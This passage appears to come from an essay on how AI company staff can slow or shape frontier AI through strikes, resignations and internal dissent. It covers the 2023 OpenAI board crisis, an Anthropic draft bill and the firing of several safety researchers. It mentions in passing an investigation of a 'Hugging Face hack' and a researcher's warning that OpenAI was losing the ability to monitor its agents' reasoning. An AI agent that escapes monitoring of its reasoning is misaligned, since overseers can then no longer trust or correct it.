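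If the staff had left, AGI would probably have come only slightly later, since they would have done the same work with Microsoft's computers. The main effect would have been to redirect the work from a company under a nonprofit board to a commercial one without such a board. A strike at one company today could have a similar result. Rivals would offer the strikers jobs within hours, and those who accepted would strengthen a competitor. Strikers who want to slow AI would therefore need to promise not to work for any frontier company during the strike.

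Transformer noted that several of OpenAI's most safety-minded employees, including Kokotajlo and Leike, appeared not to have signed the letter, though Leike did call on the board to resign. By May 2024, eight people known for their safety concerns had left. Voice had succeeded, but the employees who used it wanted their chief executive back, and those most worried about AI lost influence.

### Objecting from inside

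People who stay can object repeatedly, and they know what the company is doing now. They also make other people's resignations more effective. Hubinger confirmed Coxon's account within hours, which made it harder to dismiss, and his word carried authority because he still led Anthropic's alignment research. If everyone who agreed with Coxon had already left, no one inside could have backed him up.

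Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit. He thinks companies listen because many people in them want to do the right thing, and because they fear losing staff who come to see them as the bad guys and struggling to replace them. His example is a federal bill Anthropic drafted and privately circulated. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could have asked a single federal court for an order to stop training a dangerous model, and each order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most of the AI safety laws states had passed.

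After heavy criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. Wiblin thinks the planned changes are too small, because states still couldn't halt training themselves, and he urges employees to keep up the pressure. The episode shows that Anthropic responds to embarrassment, but it is weaker evidence that private objections work, since much of the criticism came from outside.

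Companies vary in how much dissent they tolerate. Hubinger and Marks suffered no visible penalty for what they said in September. But most of the people from AI companies in the interviews about extinction risk published by the research group Palisade were former employees. According to thezvi, current staff feel pressure from colleagues not to talk about the risk and sometimes lack permission to, especially at Anthropic.

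The most disputed case is OpenAI. On 10 September Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment there, posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A day later his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. Within about three weeks OpenAI had fired both of them and Jasmine Wang, who had posted about the danger of AI improving itself.

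Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. He says a manager told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that OpenAI was firing him for how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied leaking OpenAI's intellectual property. The three researchers said in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

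OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It also said it has never fired anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Alexander thinks the accusations were false and that OpenAI, angry about a leak on looped transformers, fired some people close to the leak to make a point. He was recruiting for a union when he wrote this, and OpenAI has not published its evidence, so an outsider can't tell who is right.

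Earlier cases were similar. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on its Superalignment team. Early in 2026 the company fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* says that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". In every case the company gave a reason other than dissent. Some of those reasons may well be true, since a person can object to a company's plans and also mishandle its secrets.

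Whatever the reasons for the firings, they may make staff more careful about what they say, even without proof of retaliation. Wang wrote that everyone still at OpenAI would conclude that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. An organised group could help by demanding that the company put its reasons in writing and let someone independent check them. Even employees who trust OpenAI's account could support that demand.
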